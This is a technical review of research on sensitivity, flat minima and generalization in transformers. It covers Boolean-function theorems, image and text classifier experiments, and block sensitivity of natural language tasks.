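The proof starts with one fixed string of length n. As in the proof of Theorem 6, random weights almost never produce vectors with nearly equal entries, so the blowup is moderate on the string and its neighbors. Flipping a bit then changes the output by at most order n^(ζ−1), where ζ is just below 1. On long strings this change is less than 2ξ, the distance between the two sides of the margin, so no flip changes the answer. The probability of an exception falls fast enough with n that its sum over all lengths is finite. By the Borel–Cantelli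 lemma, exceptions almost surely occur at only finitely many lengths.

PARITY has no strings with sensitivity 0, so almost every weight setting fails on it once the strings are long enough. The settings that continue to work have measure zero, like a line drawn across a square. The line contains infinitely many points, but a point chosen at random from the square has probability zero of landing on it.

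The result would mean little if nearly all Boolean functions had many strings with sensitivity 0, so Kövér and colleagues compare it with a function chosen uniformly at random. In such a function, a given string has sensitivity 0 if all n of its neighbors share its output, which happens with probability 2^(−n). There are 2^n strings, so the expected number with sensitivity 0 is exactly 1. For large n, this number follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability of at least one such string is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. For random transformers the probability is 1. The gap in counts is even larger, since a random function has one such string on average, while the number for a wide transformer is at least a high power of n.

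The theorem holds only for sufficiently large n, which can mean very long inputs. For a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, the exponent is 4,095/64 − 5, or about 58.98. Up to n = 534, n^58.98 is greater than 2^n, so the theorem would require more strings than exist. It cannot apply before n = 535, where about three quarters of all strings would need to have sensitivity 0. For networks the size of those Hahn and Rofin trained, with a width of 128 and two layers, the corresponding length is 206. These are only minimum values, since unspecified constants in the proof may make the true thresholds much higher.

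The theorem also covers Gaussian weights, but only if their variance is 1/(20M), where M is the number of parameters. With a million parameters, that is a standard deviation of about 0.0002, compared with 0.09 for Xavier weights at a width of 128. Kövér and colleagues believe the result extends to Xavier weights but have not proved it.

### Where the theorem and training disagree

The theorem also excludes FIRST, which has a sensitivity of 1 on every string, and Kövér and colleagues call it "provably unlearnable" for long enough inputs. But in their experiments with 100-bit strings, every transformer trained on FIRST learned it perfectly, with sensitivities clustered at the correct value of 1. MAJORITY was just as easy to learn, with sensitivities near 0 and near 50. Transformers trained on PARITY were more sensitive on some strings, but their sensitivities were still far from the correct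 profile.

The two theories differ on FIRST because they rest on different assumptions about the weights. Hahn and Rofin allow a different network at every length, as long as C stays bounded, and first-layer attention scores do not count toward C. A network for longer strings can therefore single out the first bit by giving it a higher attention score. Kövér and colleagues consider one fixed setting of the weights for all lengths. If the attention scores cannot grow, the first bit's share of the attention shrinks as the string gets longer.

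Training a new network at each length matches the first assumption, and testing on strings longer than those in training matches the second. Chiang and Cholak's networks failed to generalize FIRST from short strings to long ones, as the second assumption predicts. The theorem is therefore better read as a result about length generalization than about what a transformer can learn at a given length.

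Likewise, the set of working parameter settings has measure zero only when the same setting must work at every length. At any one length, a network that exceeds the required margin on all strings still does so after a small enough change to its weights, so the settings that work at that length have positive volume.

Gradient descent can reach a solution even if the solution set has measure zero. Kövér and colleagues connect their theorem to training through the Bayesian argument, under which a function with prior probability zero also has posterior probability zero. But in fitting a line by least squares, the best slope and intercept form a single point, which has measure zero, and gradient descent converges to it easily. Convergence depends on whether the surrounding loss slopes toward the solution, and the volume of the solution set does not determine this.

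Theorem 4.5 does not exclude MAJORITY, because MAJORITY has exponentially many strings with sensitivity 0. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the parameter settings that compute it have positive measure. Their argument about a single fixed string appears to contradict this for transformers that are wide relative to their depth. Take one nearly balanced string at each length. For almost every parameter setting, once these strings are long enough, flipping any one bit leaves the answer unchanged, but MAJORITY requires about half of these flips to change it. Intuitively, a random network has practically no chance of placing its threshold at exactly one half. If this reasoning is right, the theorem's framework separates PARITY from MAJORITY less cleanly than the conjecture suggests, and the difference between them in experiments is one of degree.

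Kövér and colleagues proved a broader result for a positive ε, which standard software uses. Such an ε limits the blowup, which makes a transformer fail on every non-constant Boolean function, including FIRST and MAJORITY, once the strings are long enough. Flipping one bit changes the output by at most a constant divided by n, which falls below the required margin as n grows. The number of functions that such transformers can compute with that margin also has an upper limit independent of n, whereas there are 2^(2^n) Boolean functions on n bits.

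This limit is not very informative at practical input lengths. With two layers and ε = 0.00001, layer normalization alone contributes a factor of about 10 billion to the constant in the limit on the effect of flipping one input bit. In practice, transformers learn FIRST and MAJORITY at lengths well below those where such a limit matters.

Theorem 4.5 also implies that a single fixed encoder should fail at the intermediate steps of the running parity too on long enough inputs, because each step has sensitivity 2 on every string, although the networks Hahn and Rofin trained handled about 300 bits. Here, average sensitivity predicts the benefit of intermediate steps better than the presence of strings with sensitivity 0 does.

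To compare tasks, Altabaa and colleagues use the simpler rule they derive from Hahn and Rofin's theory. They count a task as hard if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to n and as easy otherwise, though "easy" means only that the theory does not predict difficulty. The rule applies only to Boolean functions on uniformly random strings, which they note is a narrow basis for a general account of what transformers learn.

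### Flat minima for functions of low degree

A lack of sharp minima does not guarantee that a transformer will learn a function from limited data. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, look for such a guarantee by building flat solutions for simple functions. They consider real-valued functions that are sums of ω parities with positive coefficients, where each parity is over D positions and ω is at most the string length n.

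Their transformer has one head per layer and no layer normalization. In the first layer, each of ω positions computes one parity. It gives each of the D relevant bits an attention score of 2 · log n and everything else a score of 0. For 20-bit strings and D = 3, each relevant bit gets a weight of 0.328, and the other bits and a special output position together get 1.5 percent. The average of the relevant bits then has about D + 1 possible values. A feedforward network with 4(D + 1) units maps these values alternately to 1 and 0. A second attention layer adds up the ω parities, each multiplied by its coefficient.

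As D grows, the feedforward network has to switch between 0 and 1 more often within the same range of inputs. Its slopes become steeper, so small changes in the weights have larger effects. Lintilhac and Shaikh measure sharpness as the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight, and prove that in their construction it is at most of order ωD³. Going from parities of 2 bits to parities of 30 bits raises this bound by a factor of 3,375.

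They combine it with a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the error of a network on new data after someone adds random noise to its weights. With probability 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples, the expected loss is at most

σ² · (O(ωD³) + P) + 2 · √[(Σ²/2m) · (O(D³ + ωD · log²n)/(2σ²) + ln(1/δ))]

Here σ is the size of the noise, Σ measures how much the loss varies between strings, and P accounts for changes in sharpness caused by the noise. The first term is small when the minimum is flat, and the second is small when the weights are small and there is a lot of data. More noise increases the first term and reduces the second.

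The bound assumes that the trained network fits its data exactly and that its weights and sharpness are no larger than those of this construction. Training does not have to find the construction itself. In tests with 20-bit strings and 8,192 examples, both quantities were about a hundred times smaller in trained networks than in the construction, which supports the second assumption for the functions tested. In a separate experiment with smaller, simplified networks, the learned attention usually picked out the bits of individual parities, as in the construction, but Lintilhac and Shaikh describe close matches to the whole construction as rare.

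The gap between training and test error grew faster than linearly with D, and faster still when the function had more parities, as the bound predicts. Some networks failed to converge at D = 5, the largest value tested. Adding or removing layer normalization made no qualitative difference, so the difficulty of high-degree functions does not seem to depend on the blowup alone.

The bound is much weaker in absolute terms. For ten parities of two bits each, it is meaningful at 8,192 examples only if P comes from measurements on the construction. The version that relies on proof alone becomes meaningful only at about 2 billion examples, roughly 1,900 times the number of possible 20-bit strings.

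For PARITY, the same method gives an upper bound on the error that grows exponentially with string length when the network answers in one pass. With intermediate steps, D falls to 2 and the bound grows only linearly. Learning with steps therefore has a better guarantee, but an upper bound doesn't show how large the one-pass network's error actually is.

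## Sensitivity, flat minima and robustness in image and text classifiers

Most of the evidence so far comes from strings of bits, where flipping one bit is the smallest possible change, but images and text have no such obvious smallest change. *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues, 2025) extends the notion of sensitivity to both and compares transformers with several other kinds of classifier. It also links low sensitivity to robustness against corrupted inputs, to flat minima and to grokking, a delayed jump from memorizing the training examples to generalizing.

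### From bits to patches and words

Text classifiers already work with tokens. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token, so a 32 × 32 image with 4 × 4 patches has 64 tokens. Vasudeva and colleagues disturb one token at a time and record whether the classifier changes its prediction. For an input X of T tokens,

S = (1/T) · E[number of tokens whose disturbance changes the prediction on X]

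where E averages over training inputs and random disturbances. If the tokens are bits and the disturbance always flips them, S is the normalized sensitivity.

The disturbance can replace a token with a random one, but a random token may be very different from the original, so most experiments instead added Gaussian noise to the pixels of one patch or to one token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. The noise was large in the text experiments, which first rescaled each embedding, normally giving its entries a variance of 1, and then added noise with a variance of 15. The noisy embedding has a correlation of only about 0.25 with the original. For text, S therefore mostly measures how often the answer depends on whether a single token is present.

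### The link to Boolean functions

The theoretical part of the paper uses two kernels, which are functions K(x, y) that describe how closely a network's outputs on inputs x and y are related. The first is the covariance of the two outputs for an infinitely wide network with random weights. The second, the neural tangent kernel, describes how a small training step on x changes the output on y, as long as the weights stay close to their starting values.

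In this setting, gradient descent learns each of the parities that make up a Boolean function at its own speed. When training covers all strings, the error on a parity with eigenvalue μ shrinks in proportion to e^(−μt) over training time t. Proposition 2.1 concerns transformers with linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. It states that the eigenvalue depends only on the number of bits in the parity, and that

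μ₀ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₄ ≥ … and μ₁ ≥ μ₃ ≥ μ₅ ≥ …

Such a network learns the parity of 2 bits at least as fast as the parity of 4 bits. This ordering favors functions of low degree, and therefore of low sensitivity.

The ordering comes from Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*. With bits written as ±1, they expand the kernel in powers of c, the average of the products x_i · y_i, and show that no coefficient is negative. On three bits, with z_i for x_i · y_i, the second power is

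c² = 1/3 + (2/9) · (z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₃)

This term contributes 1/3 to the eigenvalue of the constant function and 2/9 to that of each two-bit parity. Even powers contribute only to parities of an even number of bits, and odd powers only to parities of an odd number, so we cannot use the proposition to compare the two groups.

The result does not explain why transformers differ from other networks. Yang and Salman proved the ordering for feedforward networks, and Vasudeva and colleagues acknowledge that the bias they derive resembles that of other architectures.

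One step of the proof also looks doubtful. It assumes that K depends only on how many bits of x and y match, but the attention formula it starts from also compares tokens at different positions. For example, when a string of two 2-bit tokens is compared with itself, all four bits match, yet the attention term is twice as large for 11 11 as for 11 10.

### Low sensitivity or few inputs

A function on bit strings that depends on few input bits also has low average sensitivity. An experiment with artificial data was meant to separate these two properties, using a single attention layer and sequences of 50 tokens. Each class had one "sparse" token of its own and a group of "frequent" tokens.

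In one setting, every sequence contained three copies of its class's sparse token, three frequent tokens from the same class, and two frequent tokens from the other class. Changing one token cannot remove all three copies, so a rule based on the sparse token has sensitivity S = 0, compared with 0.29 for a rule based on the frequent tokens. The trained layer relied on the sparse token, and its test accuracy fell to zero when the researchers replaced that token with the other class's sparse token.

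In another setting, the sparse token appeared once, and the frequent tokens favored the correct class by 12 to 5. The rule based on the frequent tokens was now less sensitive (0, against 0.034 for the sparse token), and the layer relied on those tokens.

The layer thus learned the less sensitive rule even when that rule involved more kinds of token. But in both settings the less sensitive rule also had the stronger signal. A linear classifier that counts tokens would also favor that rule after its first gradient step, so attention may have little to do with this preference.

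### Transformers against other classifiers

The main comparison covers four image datasets and two datasets of sentence pairs. The image networks include convolutional networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and ordinary feedforward networks (MLPs). In the text tasks, the classifier decides whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing. The text transformer uses the design of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, but the team trained it from scratch.

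| Data | Noise variance | Transformers | Other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1 | ViT-small 0.0050, ViT-simple 0.0014 | ResNet-18 0.0827, ConvMixer 0.0829, DenseNet-121 0.3673 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1 | ViT-small 0.0147 | ResNet-18 0.0516 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 5 | ViT-small 0.0098 | CNN 0.0453, MLPs 0.0505 and 0.0559 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 15 | ViT-L/16 0.0191 | ConvNeXtV2-Tiny 0.0342 |
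| MRPC (news sentences) | 15 | RoBERTa 0.002 | LSTM 0.15 |
| QQP (questions) | 15 | RoBERTa 0.03 | LSTM 0.09 |

The transformers were less sensitive in every case, but the gap ranged from less than a factor of two on ImageNet to a factor of 75 on MRPC. The sensitivities of the two CNNs on CIFAR-10 also differed by more than a factor of four.

Within each image dataset, the networks reached similar accuracy on the training images. The ImageNet models were pretrained, and both scored 85 percent, although ViT-L/16 has roughly ten times as many parameters as ConvNeXtV2-Tiny. On CIFAR-10, ViT-small had 8 layers with 32 attention heads each, and ViT-simple had 6 layers with 16 heads. The text models had four layers each and used the same optimizer.

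The MRPC result needs some caution because about two thirds of the pairs in that collection are paraphrases. A classifier that nearly always answers "yes" would be right about two thirds of the time and have a sensitivity near zero.

### Attention, patches or training recipe

Dividing images into patches is not enough to produce the low sensitivity seen in ViTs. Patches were a possible explanation because ViTs use them, most CNNs do not, and the noise is also applied in patches. The control was ConvMixer, which divides the image into patches but processes them with convolutions. Its sensitivity was almost identical to that of ResNet-18.

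This doesn't prove that attention explains the ViT's lower sensitivity, because ConvMixer differs from a ViT in other ways, including how it normalizes activations. A transformer rescales each token separately, which limits how much a very noisy patch can affect the rest of the network. ConvMixer and ResNet-18 use batch normalization, which applies fixed scaling factors after training and lets large disturbances through. This would fit another of the paper's findings, that the gap on CIFAR-10 widens as the noise gets stronger. A better test would replace only the attention step in a ViT and keep the rest of each layer.

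Training recipes also differed, with a learning rate on CIFAR-10 of 0.1 for ViT-small and 0.001 for ResNet-18. But the learning rate is unlikely to be the main cause of the difference in sensitivity. ConvMixer, trained at 0.06, was still 17 times as sensitive as ViT-small, and on Fashion-MNIST one of the MLPs had the same learning rate as the ViT and nearly six times its sensitivity. Changing the ViT's depth, number of heads or optimizer had little effect on its sensitivity.

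For text, LSTMs with random weights were already more sensitive than the transformers, so part of the gap exists before training. During training, the LSTMs became most sensitive to the last tokens, as expected for a network that overwrites its state at every step. RoBERTa's sensitivity was fairly even across positions, except at a special starting token that gathers information about the whole input. GPT-2, in which each token has access only to earlier ones, fell between the two but much closer to RoBERTa.

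The size of the gap also depends on the measure. When the team added weaker noise to the whole image at once, ResNet-18 was only about twice as sensitive as ViT-small (0.0172 against 0.0082), instead of 17 times. They prefer single-token noise because it separates the architectures more clearly, but the large ratios are partly a result of that choice. Using a different measure, Simone Bombari and Marco Mondelli found the opposite ranking, with random-weight attention layers responding more strongly to individual words than fully connected layers do.

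### Robustness to corrupted images

Low sensitivity should make a classifier more reliable on noisy inputs, and for Boolean functions this is a theorem. Suppose that each bit keeps its value with probability ρ and otherwise becomes random. Proposition 2.2 states that a function f with a maximum sensitivity of s changes its output with probability at most

½ · (1 − ρ^(s²))

The proof uses Hao Huang's 2019 theorem that the degree of a Boolean function is at most the square of its maximum sensitivity. The resulting bound on the probability that noise changes the output is often uninformative. For MAJORITY on 101 bits, the maximum sensitivity is 51, and noise that flips each bit with probability 1 percent gives a bound of 50 percent. *Trapped by simplicity* uses a simpler bound, the flip probability times the average sensitivity, which gives 8 percent, close to the true value of about 6 percent.

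Vasudeva and colleagues tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with 14 kinds of artificial corruption, such as blur, noise and fog. At mild levels of corruption, the two ViTs were more accurate than the two CNNs on almost every kind. The architectures differ in many ways, so this result is only a correlation. The team therefore also lowered the sensitivity of ViT-small directly.

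They did this in two ways. The first added noise with a variance of 0.1 to training images without changing the labels. The second added a penalty to the loss equal to the squared difference between the network's outputs on an image and on the same image with noise added to one patch. Both methods reduced sensitivity and improved accuracy on corrupted images, mainly those with noise or blur.

This is better evidence of a causal effect, because the architecture stayed the same. The improvement on noise is less surprising, since the networks had trained on noise. The ViTs were also more robust than the CNNs to weather and digital corruptions, where the interventions helped less, so low sensitivity probably explains only part of the ViTs' advantage. Applying the same penalty to a CNN until it matched the ViT's sensitivity would show how much of the difference in robustness remains.

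### Flat minima

Hahn and Rofin proved that highly sensitive functions on long bit strings have sharp minima. Vasudeva and colleagues tested whether lowering an image classifier's sensitivity makes its minimum flatter. The connection is easiest to see in a linear model, whose output is the product θ · x of weights and inputs. Any change to x has the same effect on the output as some change to θ, so a model that is robust to the first change is also robust to the second.

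They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to the weights of ViT-small, trained with and without the sensitivity penalty. The penalty reduced the average change in the output from 39.2 to 9.0, and the share of changed predictions from 53 to 40 percent. The share of changed predictions is more meaningful, because a network can reduce the average change by making all its outputs smaller, which the penalty encourages and which leaves every prediction the same.

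Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) questioned whether flatter minima are an advantage. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, they pointed out that the same function can be reached at both flat and sharp minima. For example, a network that outputs θ₂ · θ₁ · x computes the same function with weights (1, 1) as with (0.1, 10). For the squared error on one example with x = 1 and a target of 1, the second derivatives with respect to the two weights add up to 4 in the first case and about 200 in the second. Adaptive sharpness, a later measure, perturbs each weight in proportion to its size and gives both versions the same value.

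*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts test error, mainly in transformers. It used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the sharper of two models always has the higher error and −1 if it always has the lower error.

| Models | Task | Relation between sharpness and test error |
|---|---|---|
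| 56 ViTs | ImageNet | Correlation near zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, an image model pretrained on captions | ImageNet and altered versions of it | Little relation on ImageNet; flatter models consistently worse on altered versions |
| 50 versions of BERT, an early language model | Inference between sentences | Correlation of at most 0.04 |
| ResNet-18s from 200 training runs | CIFAR-10 | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the measure |
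| ViTs from 200 training runs | CIFAR-10 | No strong positive correlation; −0.68 by one measure |

Among the ResNets, sharpness predicted error within groups that shared the same data augmentation, but not across groups. Sharpness tracked the learning rate more reliably than it tracked error, with higher rates leading to flatter minima. High rates can help a network trained from scratch but can damage useful features in a pretrained one, so flatness can go with better or worse results. Vasudeva and colleagues trained the penalized ViT at a learning rate of 0.16 and the ordinary one at 0.1, so some of the difference in flatness between the two may come from the learning rate.

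As expected, sharpness correlated strongly with validation loss in the smaller experiments of *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries* (2023), which used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The negative findings of Andriushchenko and colleagues come mostly from larger datasets and pretrained models.

da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, reply that adaptive sharpness is the wrong measure for transformers. An attention head uses its query and key matrices only through their product, so multiplying one by any invertible matrix and the other by the matching inverse leaves the network unchanged. For a head with 64 dimensions, that matrix has 4,096 free entries, and adaptive sharpness corrects only for the 64 that rescale individual dimensions. The proposed alternative, geodesic sharpness, treats all equivalent weight settings as a single point and measures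 distance along curved paths between such points.

With this measure, da Silva and colleagues found strong correlations with generalization in both vision and language transformers. If this holds up, earlier studies missed a real relationship because they measured sharpness badly. But the argument for flat minima also depends on the sign of the correlation, and Andriushchenko and colleagues often found a negative one. For now, the link between low sensitivity and flatness only weakly supports the idea that low sensitivity improves accuracy on new data.

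### Sensitivity as an early sign of grokking

In the grokking experiment, a one-layer transformer learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It fitted the training examples by about epoch 500 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but test accuracy stayed low until epoch 9,800. From epoch 3,000 until then, sensitivity fell steadily while the overall size of the weights barely changed. The fall in sensitivity therefore signalled the jump in test accuracy several thousand epochs in advance.

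Someone watching the sensitivity curve without knowing the outcome could not easily tell which fall meant progress. Sensitivity also fell during the first 500 epochs, while the network was memorizing, and then rose until epoch 3,000. After the jump, it rose and fell once more.

Sensitivity can also rise during training. Vasudeva and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on the parity of 4 bits out of 40. Sensitivity rose while accuracy was still at chance, and it reached 0.1, the sensitivity of the parity function, as accuracy jumped to 100 percent. Sensitivity therefore moves toward that of the target function, which can be higher or lower than the model's initial sensitivity.

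*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) reports the same pattern with a related measure. Noise stability is the average product of a function's outputs on an input and on a noisy copy in which each token may have changed. It declined during training on noisy sparse parity, before the networks generalized.

They then added a term to the loss that rewards stability. On modular addition with the same divisor, the jump came after about 3,300 steps instead of 4,500, and sparse parity showed a similar speedup. The speedup is odd because the function being learned is less stable than the one the network starts with. One possible reason is that the reward also encourages confidence, since it is highest when the network is confident on both copies.

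### Pretrained models and changes that matter

Haris and colleagues also measured how strongly each token influences the output of pretrained GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma-2B, a small Google model with about 2 billion parameters. In inputs of 256 tokens, only 5 to 10 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence. The first and last tokens mattered most, although every token had some effect. Influence was spread less evenly than Vasudeva and colleagues found in RoBERTa trained from scratch, but Haris and colleagues measured small changes in the output, whereas Vasudeva and colleagues counted changed predictions.

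Haris and colleagues take this concentration as evidence against using average sensitivity to measure simplicity, because a classical theorem based on average sensitivity would allow up to 1,024 such tokens. The comparison is weak evidence, since at most ten tokens can each have a tenth of the total.

Low sensitivity is a disadvantage when a small change to the input should change the answer. The best evidence of this harm still comes from *Trapped by simplicity*, where transformers fail on noisy Boolean inputs. For random functions of a few bits, the best predictor on noisy inputs is rarely more sensitive than the true function and often less sensitive. When it is less sensitive, a preference for low sensitivity pulls the network away from the true function.

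Peters and colleagues also built a task in which a wrong function predicts the noisy labels about as well as the right one. Transformers learned the wrong function, but they could escape it when the loss penalized high sensitivity. If the penalty worked by favoring less sensitive functions, the right function must have been less sensitive, and something other than low average sensitivity led the networks to the wrong one.

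The paper suggests that noisy training data could cause similar problems in arithmetic and decoding error-correcting codes, where a single wrong symbol can change the result. The image experiments cannot reveal this harm because their corruptions never change the correct label. For example, a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after noise is added to one patch. In text, removing the word "not" from a question can reverse its meaning.

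## The sensitivity of natural language tasks

A preference for low sensitivity suits language tasks only if small changes to a text rarely change the right answer. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell, 2021) estimated how often such changes alter the answer in 15 tasks, from judging movie reviews to deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Sensitivity was low in simple text classification and higher in tasks that need reasoning, which were also harder for models without pretraining.

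### From single words to blocks

The words in a sentence constrain one another, so they can't always be changed independently, as bits can. In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", a plausible replacement for any one adjective is another word of praise, because the other two are positive. Replacing all three at once can make the review negative. Hahn and colleagues therefore use block sensitivity, in which groups of words change together.

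Let f(x) be the label of sentence x on a scale from −1 to 1, and let P be a set of word positions, or block. The sensitivity to that block is the variance of the label when only the words in P change:

s(f, x, P) = Var(f(X)), over plausible sentences X that match x outside P

The block sensitivity of the sentence is the largest total that any division into blocks can reach:

bs(f, x) = max Σ s(f, x, P_i), over all ways to divide x into blocks P_1, P_2, …

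A block contributes at most 1, which happens when its replacements split evenly between the labels −1 and 1. For random bits and blocks of one bit each, the sum is the ordinary sensitivity, so PARITY has a block sensitivity of n. Larger blocks can increase the sum. For MAJORITY on three bits, the string 000 has sensitivity 0 but block sensitivity 1, because replacing all three bits at random gives a majority of ones half the time.

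### Estimating it for a sentence

Hahn and colleagues generated the replacements with XLNet, a 2019 language model that can fill gaps anywhere in a sentence. For each block, it produced ten replacements with the same number of tokens as the original. For the short-text tasks, they first trained XLNet further on the task's texts so that its replacements would sound like movie reviews, for example. Most labels came from RoBERTa, which they fine-tuned for each task.

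The calculation is short enough to do by hand for one word. In the positive review "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", XLNet proposed these replacements for "funny", which include the original word:

| Replacement | RoBERTa's score |
|---|---|
| bleak | −1 |
| small | −1 |
| accurate (twice) | −0.2 |
| sexy | 0.13 |
| true | 0.5 |
| beautiful | 0.9 |
| funny (twice) | 1 |
| honest | 1 |

The mean score is 0.213 and the mean squared score is 0.616, so the variance is 0.616 − 0.213² = 0.57. (The paper gives 0.58, presumably from unrounded scores.) The review has two more sensitive blocks. One is the word "behavior", which XLNet replaced with "movies", and the other covers most of the remaining words. With all three blocks, the review's block sensitivity is 1.88. The "gorgeous, witty, seductive" review has only one sensitive block and a block sensitivity of 0.93.

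A sentence of n tokens has 2^n possible blocks, too many to try. The team considered only runs of up to eight adjacent tokens and combinations of seven equal sections of the sentence. For 20 tokens, that leaves at most 416 blocks instead of about a million. The estimate is the largest total from non-overlapping blocks on this list. On 20 short movie reviews, the team also tried every possible block. The shortcut lowered the average estimate from 1.59 to 1.35, but the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.95. Using only single words gave a correlation of 0.81.

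### Which tasks are sensitive

The team estimated sensitivity on at least 150 examples per task. Many of the tasks came from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests on which RoBERTa had approached or exceeded human performance.

| Block sensitivity | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Low | Sentiment of reviews (including SST-2, the movie reviews in GLUE), subjectivity, similarity of two sentences, duplicate questions (QQP), parts of speech, grammatical relations |
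| Slightly higher | Choosing between "himself" and "themselves" |
| Higher | Finding the word that another word depends on, grammatical acceptability (CoLA), matching questions to answers (QNLI), inference between sentences (MNLI) |
| Highest | Inference from short news passages (RTE), paraphrases in news (MRPC), resolving ambiguous pronouns (WSC) |

In one RTE example, the first sentence says that Steve Jobs resigned from Apple after an attack by other executives, and the second says that he worked for Apple. According to the models, replacing any one of five separate blocks could break the inference. For example, the inference fails if "Apple" is changed to "Google" in the second sentence.

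Most sensitivity values for text classification were below 3, while a function like PARITY would score 20 on a 20-word sentence. RTE is higher, but still far from that maximum. These language tasks are thus much closer to the functions that low-sensitivity learners handle well. MRPC is among the most sensitive of these tasks, which is another reason to doubt the near-zero sensitivity of the RoBERTa trained from scratch on that dataset.

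### Predicting difficulty

Hahn and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect simple models to fail on sensitive tasks. Suppose a classifier computes a vector for each group of k adjacent words, averages the vectors and turns the average into a score. They proved that

bs(f, x) ≤ 2L²C²k²

where C bounds the length of the vectors and L bounds how steeply the score changes with the average. Replacing a fraction p of the words moves the average by at most 2Ckp, so the variance for that block is at most 2L²C²k²p². The fractions add up to 1, so their squares add up to at most 1, however long the sentence is. A bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, has k = 1. Large weights loosen the limit by raising C or L.

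LSTMs have no such limit, but the team found that they also learn low-sensitivity functions faster. On strings of 7 to 15 bits, LSTMs fitted these functions perfectly but did little better than chance on highly sensitive ones, even after 100,000 steps. Their success on PARITY is consistent with this result, since PARITY alone needs only one bit of state, whereas the targets here were random mixtures of many parities.

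To compare tasks, the researchers measured each model's percentage reduction in errors compared with always guessing the most common label. They repeated the analysis with replacements from a second language model, u-PMLM.

| Model | Correlation with block sensitivity (XLNet) | Correlation with block sensitivity (u-PMLM) |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | −0.71 | −0.66 |
| LSTM reading in both directions | −0.82 | −0.76 |
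| RoBERTa | −0.05 | −0.07 |

The correlations are strong for the two simple models, but they come from few tasks. The team lists 18 tasks, counting each grammatical variant separately, and the p-values are consistent with about 17 tasks for the bag-of-words model and 15 for the LSTM. How evenly the labels were distributed predicted little.

The correlation may be missing for RoBERTa because it did well on nearly every task, leaving little variation to predict. Hahn and colleagues conjecture that pretraining teaches a model the sensitive computations that language requires, so that fine-tuning only has to add a low-sensitivity classifier. The correlations are consistent with this conjecture but are not a test of it.

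Sensitivity predicted RoBERTa's errors on individual movie reviews. Among 445 reviews in SST-2, the odds of a correct answer were lower by about 70 percent for the two simple models and 75 percent for RoBERTa with each additional unit of block sensitivity. The result for RoBERTa is partly circular, because a review near RoBERTa's decision boundary is more likely to get a wrong label, and its altered versions are more likely to get conflicting labels.

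### How far to trust the estimates

The method needs a model that can already do the task. With labels from an LSTM that performed at chance on RTE, it gave a sensitivity of about 0.5 for every input. Random labelling errors, by contrast, raise the estimate. If all the replacements for a block deserve the same label but the model gets a tenth of them wrong, the variance is 4 · 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.36 instead of 0. Choosing the best of several hundred blocks, each with only ten replacements, also favors blocks where such errors happen to be common.

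The researchers therefore asked people to label altered versions of 60 reviews from SST-2 and 30 items from RTE. People rejected 11 to 18 percent of the altered texts as nonsense. RoBERTa's label matched the most common human label 80 to 85 percent of the time on SST-2 and 72 percent on RTE. Sensitivities based on human labels correlated with the original estimates at 0.85 and 0.91. For RTE, they were lower than the original estimates, but RTE's sensitivity still exceeded SST-2's by about 1.3.

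This is good evidence that the difference between the two tasks does not come from RoBERTa's errors alone, but it does not cover the other tasks. Some of the difference may still come from ambiguity, since individual annotators agreed with the most common label less often on RTE (79 percent) than on SST-2 (87 to 92 percent). Subtracting the effect of ambiguity would be difficult. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) found no simple relation between annotator disagreement and model-based measures of difficulty across 29 models.

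In a second experiment, thirty people, rather than models, chose which parts of a text to change. They rewrote separate parts to reverse the text's label and earned a bonus for each additional part they found. They found more in RTE, although they could change only one of its two sentences. Within each task, the agreement between the number of changes and estimated sensitivity was much weaker. People found only about 6 percent more changes for each additional unit of sensitivity.

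Length is another possible confounder, because a longer text can contain more blocks. In text classification, sensitivity stopped rising with length after the first few words, and length did not predict errors on SST-2. But sensitivity kept rising in the GLUE tasks as a group, and the correlations across tasks do not control for length.

It is also unclear whether block sensitivity predicts difficulty better than measures that require less computation. *No Simple Answer to Data Complexity* (Cook, Lalor and Abbasi, 2025) compared seven measures of the difficulty of individual examples, using 220 trained classifiers. Ranking examples by their loss during training gave results similar to those of measures that require more computation, but the comparison did not include block sensitivity.

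### Sensitivity of prompted models

Later studies applied the idea of sensitivity to language models that receive the task in a prompt. The 2021 study treated sensitivity as a property of the task, because replacing part of the input could change the right answer. A prompted model may also change its answer when only the wording of the instructions changes, and in that case low sensitivity is desirable.

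*How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* (Lu, Schuff and Gurevych, 2023) applied the 2021 replacement method to five datasets with six models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. It measured a model's sensitivity to a text as the share of its answers, across the text and its altered versions, that differed from its most common answer. Across models and prompts, sensitivity had a correlation of −0.88 with accuracy. Some prompts contained the correct answer, which made most models accurate and almost completely insensitive to the text, and this probably inflated the correlation. The correlation was −0.55 when the models always chose their most likely next token instead of sampling.

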